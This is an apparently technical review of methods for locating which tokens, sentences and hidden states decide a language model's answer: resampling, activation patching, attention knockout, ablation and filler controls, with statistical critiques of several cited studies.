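In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 wrong solutions from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and had Llama 3 8B generate 64 continuations after every token. They define the critical token as the first one after which none of the 64 continuations is correct, provided that fewer than 5% are correct at every later position. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

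All but one of the 200 solutions had a token that met the full definition, but the definition nearly guarantees this. Nothing comes after the last token of a wrong solution, so the last token should qualify if no earlier one does. The definition also implies that at least one of the 64 continuations sampled from one token earlier was correct, so the share of correct continuations could have fallen to zero from 50% or from only 2%.

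Lin and colleagues got a more informative result when they blocked the critical token and made the model choose another. About 30% of continuations were then correct, and over 90% of the problems had at least one correct continuation among 64. But the solution may already have been likely to fail before the critical token. If the model would have picked that token half of the time, its chance of success before that step was only about 15%.

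The critical token usually differed from the token that annotators had marked as the error (in 65 of the GSM8K solutions and 87 of the MATH ones). It came before the marked error in 33 GSM8K and 56 MATH solutions, perhaps because an earlier choice of words had made the mistake hard to avoid. It came after the marked error in 32 GSM8K and 31 MATH solutions, so at least one continuation had still reached the right answer with the error already in the text. Of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K, 32 were numbers, 18 were function words and 15 were punctuation marks, so a rule that marks only names and numbers would miss many of them.

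Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, start from correct solutions instead. They replace each token in turn with the model's second choice and then its third, and finish each version with greedy decoding. A token is critical if both versions end in a wrong answer. Often fewer than 12% of tokens are critical. This method takes two continuations per token instead of 64, but a single greedy continuation can't distinguish an alternative that leads to a correct answer 45% of the time from one that never does. The definition also sets no minimum probability for the alternatives, so where the model is nearly certain, its second and third choices could be word fragments that would spoil any text.

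### Combining resampling with uncertainty

Resampling only where entropy is high would avoid most of the computation, but at some of those positions the likely tokens are just near-synonyms, as Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) point out in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*. Their method picks the positions with the highest entropy, tries several alternative tokens at each one and samples continuations. It counts a position as a fork if, for any alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a threshold.

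The method was developed for a task in which Qwen3-8B decides whether two figures in a financial report refer to the same fact. Applied to the opera house question, it would reject a choice between two wordings that never affects the city. But it doesn't measure how often the city changes when the original token is kept. If the original reply named Copenhagen and the model names another city 40% of the time whatever the wording, a 30% threshold would count every harmless synonym as a fork. Sampling continuations after the original token too, and comparing the two rates, would prevent this. Because the method starts from high-entropy tokens, it also misses forks where the model is confident.

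In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) find the position in the first 2,048 tokens of a solution where the model is least confident, sample 32 continuations from there and take the most common answer. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, 83% of the chosen positions were in the middle of a key reasoning step or just after one. They conclude that these positions are important for correctness, but they don't report what share of all tokens are in or just after a key step. In a mathematical solution, that could be most of them.

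The confidence formula is also a problem. The method averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position and picks the position where the average is lowest. The average is −2.3 if all ten tokens have a probability of 0.1, and −4.2 if one has 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. So the method as printed picks positions where the model is most certain. In a test with one model on AIME24, accuracy was 86.0% whether the method chose positions by this rule, by its exact opposite or by entropy. The 83% describes where the method branches, and is poor evidence that those tokens decide the answer.

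### Sentences instead of tokens

Token-by-token scans are impractical for long reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per position, scanning a solution of that length takes about 14,400 continuations sentence by sentence, or 420,000 token by token.

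For each sentence they compare two sets of final answers. In one set the model continues after the original sentence. In the other it starts from just before the sentence and writes its own replacement. If the replacement says the same thing, the comparison is uninformative, so they keep only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning, as judged by a model that measures the similarity of sentences. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, which is zero if they match and grows as they move apart:

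$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ the replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers that follow them. The filter can leave very little data. If 90 of 100 replacements repeat the original point, the second set contains ten answers.

By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered most. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning was leading to 20, which counts four binary digits for each base-16 digit and wrongly includes a leading zero. Its 13th sentence proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and Bogdan and Macar report that replacing this sentence usually led to a wrong answer.

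Bogdan and colleagues also tried the older method of interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing an immediate answer, which made calculations look most important. A calculation changes what the model can answer at that point, but the model may have been bound to do it ever since it chose its plan. The opera house question has the same ambiguity. Forcing the model to name a city straight after "Utzon" tests whether the name helps an immediate answer. The model has to be allowed to continue if the test is to show whether the name matters once the model can add whatever else it would normally write.

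Sentences also make more natural replacements because the model writes them itself and can express the same idea in other words. But replacing a whole sentence is less precise. For example, "It was designed by Jørn Utzon, who was born in Copenhagen" names both the architect and the city, so replacing it can't separate their effects. A researcher could test whole sentences first, then the names and numbers inside the important ones.

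### Inserting doubt after an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tests tokens that express confidence rather than facts. Four models solved mathematics problems step by step, and after each step gave one confidence value for that step and another for the solution so far. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step. On another benchmark, it identified that step exactly in 85 of 100 faulty solutions. He then cut solutions off after the wrong step, set both confidence values to 95% or 10%, and sampled eight continuations of each version. He did the same after correct steps. In a further version, he kept the model's own values and added a sentence saying that the step contained an error.

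| Correct final answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an error, own values | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| After an error, 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| After an error, 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| After an error, told of the error | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| After a correct step, 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| After a correct step, 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

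The 95% and 10% versions differ only in the stated numbers, so those numbers caused the gains of 3.7 to 22.5 points. Tokens with no information about the problem can therefore change whether the answer is right. Marking a step as doubtful also did harm when the step was correct. If $g$ is the gain after an error and $l$ the loss after a correct step, marking steps as doubtful helps on balance only if more than $l/(g+l)$ of the marked steps are wrong. This threshold is 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral.

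The models' own confidence values couldn't provide such markings, because they averaged at least 95% at the first error and distinguished wrong steps from correct ones barely better than chance.

The first row also shows that a model can recover from an error without help. Theron used only problems that the model sometimes solved. On these, Qwen recovered from about one error in five, while Phi-4 almost never did.

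### From mathematics to recalled facts

Of these results, only those on HotpotQA and MMLU concern factual questions, and MMLU also includes calculations. Resampling and its standard errors work the same way for any answer that can be graded, but the measured rates, especially the recovery rates, are less likely to transfer. A model that has made an arithmetic mistake can redo the calculation from the numbers in the question, whereas a model that has credited the opera house to Gehry has to recall the right architect, because it can't derive his name from the question.

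The low importance of fact-retrieval sentences in Thought Anchors doesn't carry over to factual answers either. The facts in those solutions were mostly formulas and details of the problem, which the model could restate at any time. A recalled fact that isn't in the question, such as "Utzon", could matter much more. There is also no good evidence that punctuation forks are common in short factual replies, since the clearest examples come from multi-step calculations.

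### When a swap misleads

Forcing an improbable token shows what the model would do in a situation it rarely reaches. If "Frank" lowers accuracy by 60 points but has a probability of only 0.001, it accounts for 0.06 points of the model's error rate on this question. Reporting each token's probability next to its effect helps readers distinguish a token's effect when forced from its contribution to the error rate. Bigelow and colleagues leave out tokens with a probability below 5%. This keeps the test realistic, but it removes every alternative at steps where one token has nearly all the probability, including steps where that token is wrong.

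Text the researcher writes can also affect the model differently from text the model writes itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that hand-made edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with resampling. They recommend sampling many continuations and selecting those that have the desired property. For the opera house question, that means collecting replies in which the model itself named Gehry, which works only if the model names him often enough.

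The model may also correct the swapped-in name later in the reply. For example, the reply might read "Frank Gehry", then "no, Jørn Utzon", and end with Copenhagen. The final answer would then show no effect, even though the wrong name changed the text. Recording both the first and last city in the reply reveals such corrections. If the length limit cuts off the continuation before the correction, the reply counts as wrong.

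Removing a fact has a similar weakness, since the model may restore it. Macar and colleagues treat this as a separate problem for reasoning steps. If a researcher blocks "Jørn" after "designed by", the model might write "the Danish architect Jørn Utzon". Searching the continuations for "Utzon" shows how often blocking the token removed the name.

Finally, either of two tokens can be enough to produce the correct answer. In "The architect, a Dane named Jørn Utzon, was born in", either "Dane" or "Utzon" might lead the model to Copenhagen. Suppose 80% of replies are correct with both words, 78% if only one is changed and 20% if both are. Testing one token at a time would make both look irrelevant. Testing every pair in a 200-token answer would take 597,000 continuations (30 for each of 19,900 pairs), so it is more practical to change whole facts together. The question can also supply the same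 information, and editing it would change what is being asked.

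## Changing activations and blocking attention

Swapping "Utzon" for "Gehry" can make the name look irrelevant if the question alone is enough for the model to produce "Copenhagen". To separate the effect of the name from that of the question, researchers can change the model's internal computation instead of the words. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In attention knockout, they block some token positions from attending to others. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so researchers use them on open models.

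### Copying a hidden state

Patching takes two runs. In the source run, the question is followed by "It was designed by Jørn Utzon, who was born in". The target run has "Frank Gehry" in place of "Jørn Utzon". The researcher runs the model on the source text and stores its hidden states, then runs it on the target text and overwrites the state at one layer $l$ and position $t$:

$$h^{\text{target}}_{l,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{l,t}$$

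The layers above $l$ then continue from the copied vector. If "Copen" becomes more probable than in the unpatched target run, the vector carries information that those layers can use to produce the city's name.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, measure how much of the source run's behaviour returns. With $\ell$ as the logit of the source run's answer token, the score is

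$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

If the logit of "Copen" is 15 in the source run, 9 in the target run and 12 after the patch, the score is 0.5. The score is above 1 if the patch raises the logit above 15, and below 0 if the patch lowers it below 9.

The architecture guarantees some of these scores. Below the first layer, a token's state is only its fixed vector, so copying the vectors for the whole name is the same as rewriting the name. At the last layer, the state at "in" alone determines the next-token probabilities, so copying it always gives a score of 1. The layers in between show where information about the architect moves from the name to "in". A patch at "in" in a middle layer can still fail, because the layers above it still attend to the earlier positions, which contain "Gehry".

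Patching in the opposite direction, from the Gehry run into the Utzon run, tests whether the model needs the state. The two directions can give different results. If the question and the name can each lead to Copenhagen, overwriting the name's state may not change the answer, even though the same state is enough to restore it when other sources are missing.

### Cutting an attention link

In layer $l$, attention gives position $i$ a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and the attention weight $A_l(i,j)$ is the weight on position $j$'s vector. A knockout sets chosen weights to zero. To test whether the prediction depends on "Utzon", the researcher could zero the weights on the name at the position of "in" and check whether "Copen" becomes less probable.

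That isn't enough, because "who", "was" and "born", which lie between the name and "in", can attend to the name and pass information on. Information can also move from the name to later positions in layers below the blocked ones. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method for factual recall, acknowledges this second limitation. Blocking every later position from attending to "Utzon" in every layer prevents both.

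Knockout can also test whether either of two sources is enough. The researcher blocks attention to the name alone, then to "Sydney Opera House" in the question alone, then to both. If "Copen" stays probable when only one source is blocked, whichever it is, but becomes improbable when both are, the model can use either source.

Patching and knockout first became common in studies of where models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The first records the probability of the correct answer, the second adds noise to the question's subject tokens, and the third keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the first run. The decisive states were in the middle layers at the subject's last token ("House" in the running example).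 Editing the stored fact also worked best there. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the lower layers add facts about the subject to its representation, and that attention later extracts the requested fact.

The roles of attention and MLPs vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs at the last subject token in Qwen-based models. These studies used short prompts for a single fact, so they give little evidence about how a model uses a fact it has already written, such as the architect's name.

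### Two routes to a probe's prediction

Luo and colleagues used knockout to find out where a probe at the answer gets its information. They tested six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models. They took 2,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing from each of PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

For a probe that reads layer $k$, they zero out attention from all later positions to the question's subject and property tokens in layers 1 to $k$. This prevents information from those tokens from reaching the answer through an earlier layer. They apply the same probe before and after the block. If its prediction flips between correct and hallucinated, they call the reply question-anchored, and otherwise they call it answer-anchored.

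The probe's probability changed substantially in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the other. This alone is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the groups are defined by whether the prediction changed. That rule would split any sample into a sensitive and an insensitive group, even if sensitivity varied smoothly. A control that blocked randomly chosen question tokens is more informative. It had much less effect, so the subject and property supply information that the probe uses.

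Luo and colleagues ran two more tests on these groups. In the first, they took correctly answered questions and replaced the subject with one from another question, but kept the answer. In the running example, the question might now ask about the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao while the answer stays "Copenhagen". The probe's prediction flipped far more often for question-anchored replies than for answer-anchored ones. Replacing random tokens flipped fewer predictions in both groups, which suggests that the effect isn't just a reaction to disturbed text. In the second test, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. Predictions again changed a lot for question-anchored replies and little for answer-anchored ones.

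They had suspected two mechanisms because of an earlier measurement, called saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by the effect of a small change in that weight on the probe's loss:

$$S_l(i,j) = \left| A_l(i,j)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_l(i,j)} \right|$$

The saliency scores for attention from the question to the answer formed two peaks, one of them near zero. Part of that peak may consist of answers that the probe classified correctly with high confidence, because saliency also depends on the probe's loss. For a logistic probe, the derivative of the loss contains the factor $\hat p - z$, the difference between the predicted probability and the true label. If the probe predicts 0.99 for a correct answer, this factor is −0.01 and the saliency is close to zero, however much the probe depends on the question.

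### The link to what the model knows

Question-anchored replies were more often correct than answer-anchored ones, and on PopQA they tended to concern more popular people and works. When Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it could answer a question with high confidence, the results followed the same pattern. They conclude that a model relies on information flowing from the question to the answer when it has learned the fact, and on patterns in its own answer when it hasn't.

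A simpler explanation would fit these results. The probe may tend to predict "hallucinated" whenever information from the question is missing. Blocking the question would then flip its "correct" predictions and leave its "hallucinated" predictions unchanged. The question-anchored group would consist mostly of replies the probe had originally classified as correct, so its replies would be more accurate and concern better-known entities. Replacing the subject or removing the question would also flip predictions mainly in this group. Comparing the two groups only among replies with the same original prediction would test this explanation.

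One of the paper's checks makes the alternative more plausible. Luo and colleagues report similar knockout results for probes at the token before the exact answer, where the hidden state can't contain the answer because the model hasn't processed it yet. If a probe's prediction there doesn't change under the block, it must come from earlier words in the reply, from what remains of the question, or from the probe's default.

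A separate classifier could predict from the unaltered hidden states which group a reply belongs to, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets. Luo and colleagues describe this as self-awareness, but it shows only that the group can be read from the hidden states. Reading it is easy if the groups largely match the probe's original predictions.

They also used the grouping to improve detection. One method trains a separate probe for each group and weights their outputs by the predicted group. The other strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question, depending on the predicted group. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

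| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer logit | 0.854 | 0.709 | 0.613 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two probes, assigned at random | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.799 | 0.666 |
| Two probes, weighted by predicted group | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

The two weighted probes scored 0.032 to 0.044 higher than the ordinary one, so the grouping is useful whatever causes it. Adjusting attention produced a larger gain, but it also trains extra parameters in every layer together with the probe. Training the same parameters without the predicted group would show how much of that gain comes from the grouping.

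### What the answer token adds

Correctness is easiest to read at the last exact answer token, but the knockout results show that in question-anchored replies this token does not carry the signal by itself. Attention brings information from "Sydney Opera House" and "born" into the vector at the end of "Copenhagen", and the probe's prediction changes when that attention is blocked. The answer token is a good place to read correctness because the model's information about the question and the answer comes together there, but it is not necessarily the source of the signal.

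"Copenhagen" is also neither correct nor incorrect without a question. A probe that makes the same prediction from the answer alone may be using other claims in the reply, the obscurity of the name or the style of the sentence. A long reply such as "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education" contains a lot besides the city that the probe could use.

Luo and colleagues recorded the probe's prediction instead of the model's choice of city, and they didn't block the architect's name in replies like the running example. To learn whether "Utzon" helps the model name Copenhagen, a researcher would block the name before the city and measure the probability of "Copen", or let the model continue and grade what it writes.

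### Patching between right and wrong completions

Akarlar did measure the model's output. This single-author preprint from April 2026 uses the 27 of 61 prompts for which Qwen2.5-1.5B gave both right and wrong completions at a temperature of 0.7. Patching between two completions of the same prompt avoids any difference in the question. (The summary table counts 13 split prompts with a false premise, but the full list has 12, which is the number needed for a total of 27.)

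For the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", one completion correctly begins with Naypyidaw and another begins with Yangon. Akarlar copied the hidden state at one layer, at the first generated token, from one completion into the other and let the model continue. He ran 24 trials in each direction at each of the 28 layers, three for each of eight prompts.

Patching a state from a wrong completion into a right one produced a wrong answer in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Patching a state from a right completion into a wrong one produced a right answer in at most 33.3%, at layer 24. States from right completions of other prompts and states from other wrong completions of the same prompt each corrected the answer in 12.5% of trials. Resampling the prompt without a patch gave a right answer 10.4% of the time. Akarlar concludes that a hallucination is like a basin that a model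 enters easily but leaves only with sustained intervention.

The 10.4% baseline applies only to correction. The baseline for corruption is how often the model answers wrongly without patching, which was 55% in the first round of sampling (297 of the 540 completions for the split prompts). Averaged across layers, patching produced wrong answers in 68.5% of trials, 13.5 points above that baseline. Correction averaged 16.0%, 5.6 points above its baseline. Most of the difference between 68.5% and 16.0% therefore reflects how often this model is wrong on these prompts.

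Even this comparison is uncertain because it depends on which eight prompts Akarlar patched. Across all 27 prompts, 32% of the original completions were right. Even the eight prompts with the fewest right completions averaged 16%, which is above the reported 10.4%. Chance could explain that gap if the patched prompts were among those with the fewest right completions. In that case, the natural rate of wrong answers would be about 75% to 80%, higher than the average corruption rate.

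A better control would keep the first token of a right completion and regenerate the rest without a patch, or with a state from another right completion. If few of these continuations were wrong, the patch would have caused most of the errors in the corruption experiment. Akarlar ran the equivalent control for correction, using two wrong completions, but reports none for corruption.

The results for a single condition also vary. All figures below are for a patch at layer 20, with 24 trials each. They cover only the first generated token, except the range, which covers several steps.

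| Analysis | Wrong completions corrected | Right completions corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep over all layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Sweep over generation steps | 29.2% | 58% to 67% |
| Sweep over the number of patched steps | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | not reported |

The claim that correction needs sustained intervention comes from the third analysis, where the rate rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four. But a single step also gave 33.3% in the comparison with controls. That figure may be a mislabeled result from layer 24, but even without it, the single-step rate ranges from 12.5% to 29.2%. The rise in the third analysis is also only from 3 to 8 successes out of 24, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17.

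Picking the best of 28 layers exaggerates the peaks. If the true correction rate were 16% at every layer and the trials were independent, at least one layer would reach 33.3% in more than half of experiments. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, at least one would reach the 87.5% peak, also in more than half of experiments. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers chosen in advance.

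Correction may also be hard partly because of the text the model has already written. By the time of the patch, this text includes the start of "Yangon", and the patch doesn't remove it. Later tokens can attend to it directly, and the layers below the patch still represent it. To answer correctly, the model would have to retract the city it has started to name. This would make correction hard even if the wrong hidden state were no more stable than the right one.

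The same problem affects Akarlar's estimate of when the model commits to an answer. The next-token distributions for right and wrong completions are identical before the first generated token and differ immediately afterwards for 23 of 25 prompts. But two completions that start with different tokens usually have different distributions from then on, even if both are right. Comparing groups of right completions with each other would show how much of this difference relates to correctness.

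### Why an effect doesn't prove normal use

A successful patch shows that a model can use a state in the altered run, but not that it relied on that state in the original run. If patching in the state at "Utzon" restores Copenhagen in the Gehry run, the model can use the name to produce the city. In the original reply, though, the model might have found Copenhagen from the question, in which case it would have written the city even without the name.

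The copied vector also contains more than one fact. The state at "Utzon" may represent that he was Danish, and the model could guess Copenhagen because it is Denmark's capital. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such correlated variables among the main risks of patching, along with hidden states that never occur in ordinary use and multiple circuits that produce the same behaviour. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and patches from unrelated states.

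Patching in a state from an unrelated question can have a large effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) patched the last token of 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly. A state from a matched question corrected more than half of the answers, but a state from a random question still corrected 13 (31%). With only two possible answers, any disturbance has a good chance of producing the right one. A wrong birthplace is harder to correct by accident, but many disturbances can change a correct birthplace to a wrong one. Tests that try to make right answers wrong therefore need the random-question control more than tests that try to correct wrong answers.

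The choice of position needs a control too. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the hidden states at the tokens of a model's written reasoning with states from a run without reasoning. It then does the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other positions and averages over several draws. In the opera house reply, also patching "designed" and "who" would show whether patching "Utzon" has a larger effect than patching arbitrary words.

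### Ablation and apparent self-repair

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Researchers have often found that other components then seem to compensate, which they call self-repair. Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, because the model's behaviour partly survives the ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these components were active all along and pushing in the opposite direction. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that supported the correct answer. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the models' preference for the correct answer by 53% to 57%.

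They then varied the strength of this change on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They repeatedly measured the contribution $E_r$ of another component $r$ to the correct answer. Between −1 and 1, it followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B reduced support for the correct answer by 5.7 in the normal run but increased it by 8.7 under strong interventions outside the natural range. If it were measured only after the deletion, it would look like a backup for the core neurons, even though it works against them in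 the normal model.

They also show that ordinary ablation doesn't remove the same amount of signal from every example. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two activations and $\Delta$ is the opposite statement's activation minus the current one, setting the neuron to $v$ corresponds to

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, so $m = 2$. For the true statement, $\Delta = -2$, and setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which pushes it further than a full swap. For the false statement, $\Delta = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$, so setting the neuron to zero doubles its signal that the statement is false. Setting the neuron to its average avoids this in the example, but still gives very different strengths when $\Delta$ is small.

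Given these findings, a knockout that has little effect does not prove that the model ignored the blocked token. If blocking "Utzon" hardly changes the probability of "Copen", the model may not have used the name, the question may have supplied the city, or a component that normally opposes the name's influence may have stopped doing so. Blocking both the name and the question tests the second explanation. Testing the third requires changing the name's signal by several amounts and measuring the other components each time. A large effect is also hard to interpret if the signal is changed by only one amount, because that change may have pushed the model well beyond its normal range.

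Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task, read the answer at one token, and selected components whose weights point to words such as "true" and "false". On a different task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small fit the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. It is not yet known whether the rule holds when a model writes a longer factual answer.

### The next token and the final answer

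Many patching studies, including the one by Wong and colleagues, measure only the next token. Wong and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict which option the model would choose. The probes could identify the position of that option immediately after the last option, before the text reached "Answer:". But patching only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads had a negligible effect at that point. The effect became large only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter.

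Despite the failed patch, earlier positions held information that could change the answer. Copying the whole hidden state at the line breaks after the options gave faithfulness scores of 0.70 to 1.02 when the options were matched by content. Copying only the direction of a correctness probe at those positions gave scores between −0.28 and 0.05 with the same matching, but 0.38 to 0.87 with options matched by letter. Some of the information was therefore in the probe's direction, but whether that direction had an effect depended on which option's state was copied.

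Changing the next token also doesn't necessarily change the final answer. If a patch makes the model write "Jørn" instead of "Frank", the reply could still end with the wrong city. Similarly, most of the edited replies in *On the Tip of the Tongue* began with the right token, but under 40% ended in a correct answer.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, measure both outcomes in a number puzzle. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine numbers until it reaches a target. The model can also use a command to go back to an earlier state. In one puzzle the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. Multiplying 10 by 50 keeps a solution within reach, because 500 − 75 = 425. Other moves can make the target unreachable from the remaining numbers, but the model can still succeed by going back. For every intervention, they recorded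 whether the target was reachable from the next state without going back, and whether the final expression was correct.

By the end of a solution, a probe could predict the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet adding vectors associated with correctness to the hidden states didn't reliably improve the final answer or make the next state more likely to be one that could reach the target. In a test on 256 puzzles, one method corrected 5 final answers and spoiled 4, while another corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Changes in whether the next state could reach the target were similarly rare and went in both directions. The interventions did affect what the model wrote, changing the length of its solutions and how often it went back.

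This model is tiny and doesn't recall facts, so its results may not carry over to questions about architects, but the two measurements do. A researcher can patch activations before the architect's name, record which name the model writes next, and then grade the city in the full reply. If the patch changes the name but not the city, it affected only a non-decisive fact. If the city changes too, the researcher can regenerate from the new name without the patch to see whether the name alone is enough to change the city.

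## Measuring what the other facts in the answer contribute

Suppose changing the architect's name from "Utzon" to "Gehry" also changes the city. The swap shows that the name affects the answer, but not how. "Utzon" might supply information the model needs, or it might make related facts easier to recall. It might also help just by adding tokens before the city, because the model runs through all its layers again for each one. Researchers can separate these explanations by editing the facts around the answer in several ways and measuring accuracy after each edit.

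### Removing, replacing and falsifying a fact

The researcher places some text between the question and the answer, samples many answers and grades only the city. The table shows possible results for the opera house question, with invented percentages.

| Text before the answer | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% |
| Filler of equal length | "Let me think." several times | 46% |
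| True but unrelated fact | "Marie Curie discovered polonium." | 48% |
| Relevant true fact | "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House." | 75% |
| Relevant false fact | "Frank Gehry designed the Sydney Opera House." | 15% |

Removing the relevant fact lowers accuracy from 75% to 40%, so the fact contributes 35 points in total. Replacing it with filler recovers 6 of those points, which must come from the extra tokens because the filler has no useful content. Using an unrelated fact instead of filler recovers another 2, which any factual text might add. The remaining 27 points come from the relevant fact's information about the question.

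Compared with the 48% for an unrelated fact, the true fact adds 27 points and the false fact takes away 33, which makes a gap of 60 points between them. A study that compared only true and false facts couldn't separate these two effects.

The choice of false fact also determines what the test measures. "Frank Gehry" suggests a particular wrong city, so using his name tests whether the model answers with that city. Giving a wrong completion date but keeping the right architect tests whether an error makes the model less accurate in general. The true fact shouldn't mention Copenhagen, even in another context, because the model might then repeat a city already in the text.

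Questions differ a lot in difficulty, so each question should appear in every condition. If $d_q$ is the difference in accuracy between two conditions for question $q$, the estimated effect over $Q$ questions is the average of the $d_q$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_q$ divided by $\sqrt{Q}$. Sampling more answers per question makes each $d_q$ more precise, but it can't make up for having few questions.

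### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran several of these comparisons on three reasoning models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning can be switched off in all three, so the same stored knowledge is available with and without it. They tested the models on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items ask for a product's manufacturer, an artist's music label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

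Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that answers correctly in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 0.05 and a pass@10 of about 0.42. Pass@k measures how often the model is right when $k$ is low, and whether it can produce the answer at all when $k$ is high. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets and nearly doubled it in some cases.

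When $k$ is high, a model can also succeed by lucky guessing. If a question asks for a year, 100 varied guesses may well include the right one. This is less of a problem on EntityQuestions, where Gekhman and colleagues chose question types with many possible answers. Their summary score is the relative gain in pass@k, averaged over all $k$ up to 100 with weights proportional to $k$. About three quarters of the weight therefore falls on $k$ above 50. Weaker models gained more by this score, partly because the same absolute gain is a larger relative gain when the starting point is low.

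In the filler condition, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered again with its reasoning replaced by "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. The table gives accuracy for a single attempt. The last three rows leave out 25 and 39 questions for which the model never produced one of the required kinds of reasoning.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
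| Filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Full reasoning that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Full reasoning that states only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Some of the filler's benefit could come from switching the model into a mode in which it usually performs better. A control used a single copy of "Let me think." in the same mode. The longer filler did better, which is good evidence that the model uses the extra tokens for computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with filler length up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

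In the table's single-attempt results, filler gave 5.6 of the roughly 7.3 points gained from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and 9.7 of the roughly 11.2 gained on EntityQuestions. Related facts therefore seem to account for less than half of the single-attempt gain, although Gekhman and colleagues conclude that they account for most of the gain from reasoning. Their conclusion may hold for pass@k at large $k$, where filler fell well short of full reasoning. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more for reaching difficult answers at least once than for the accuracy of an ordinary reply.

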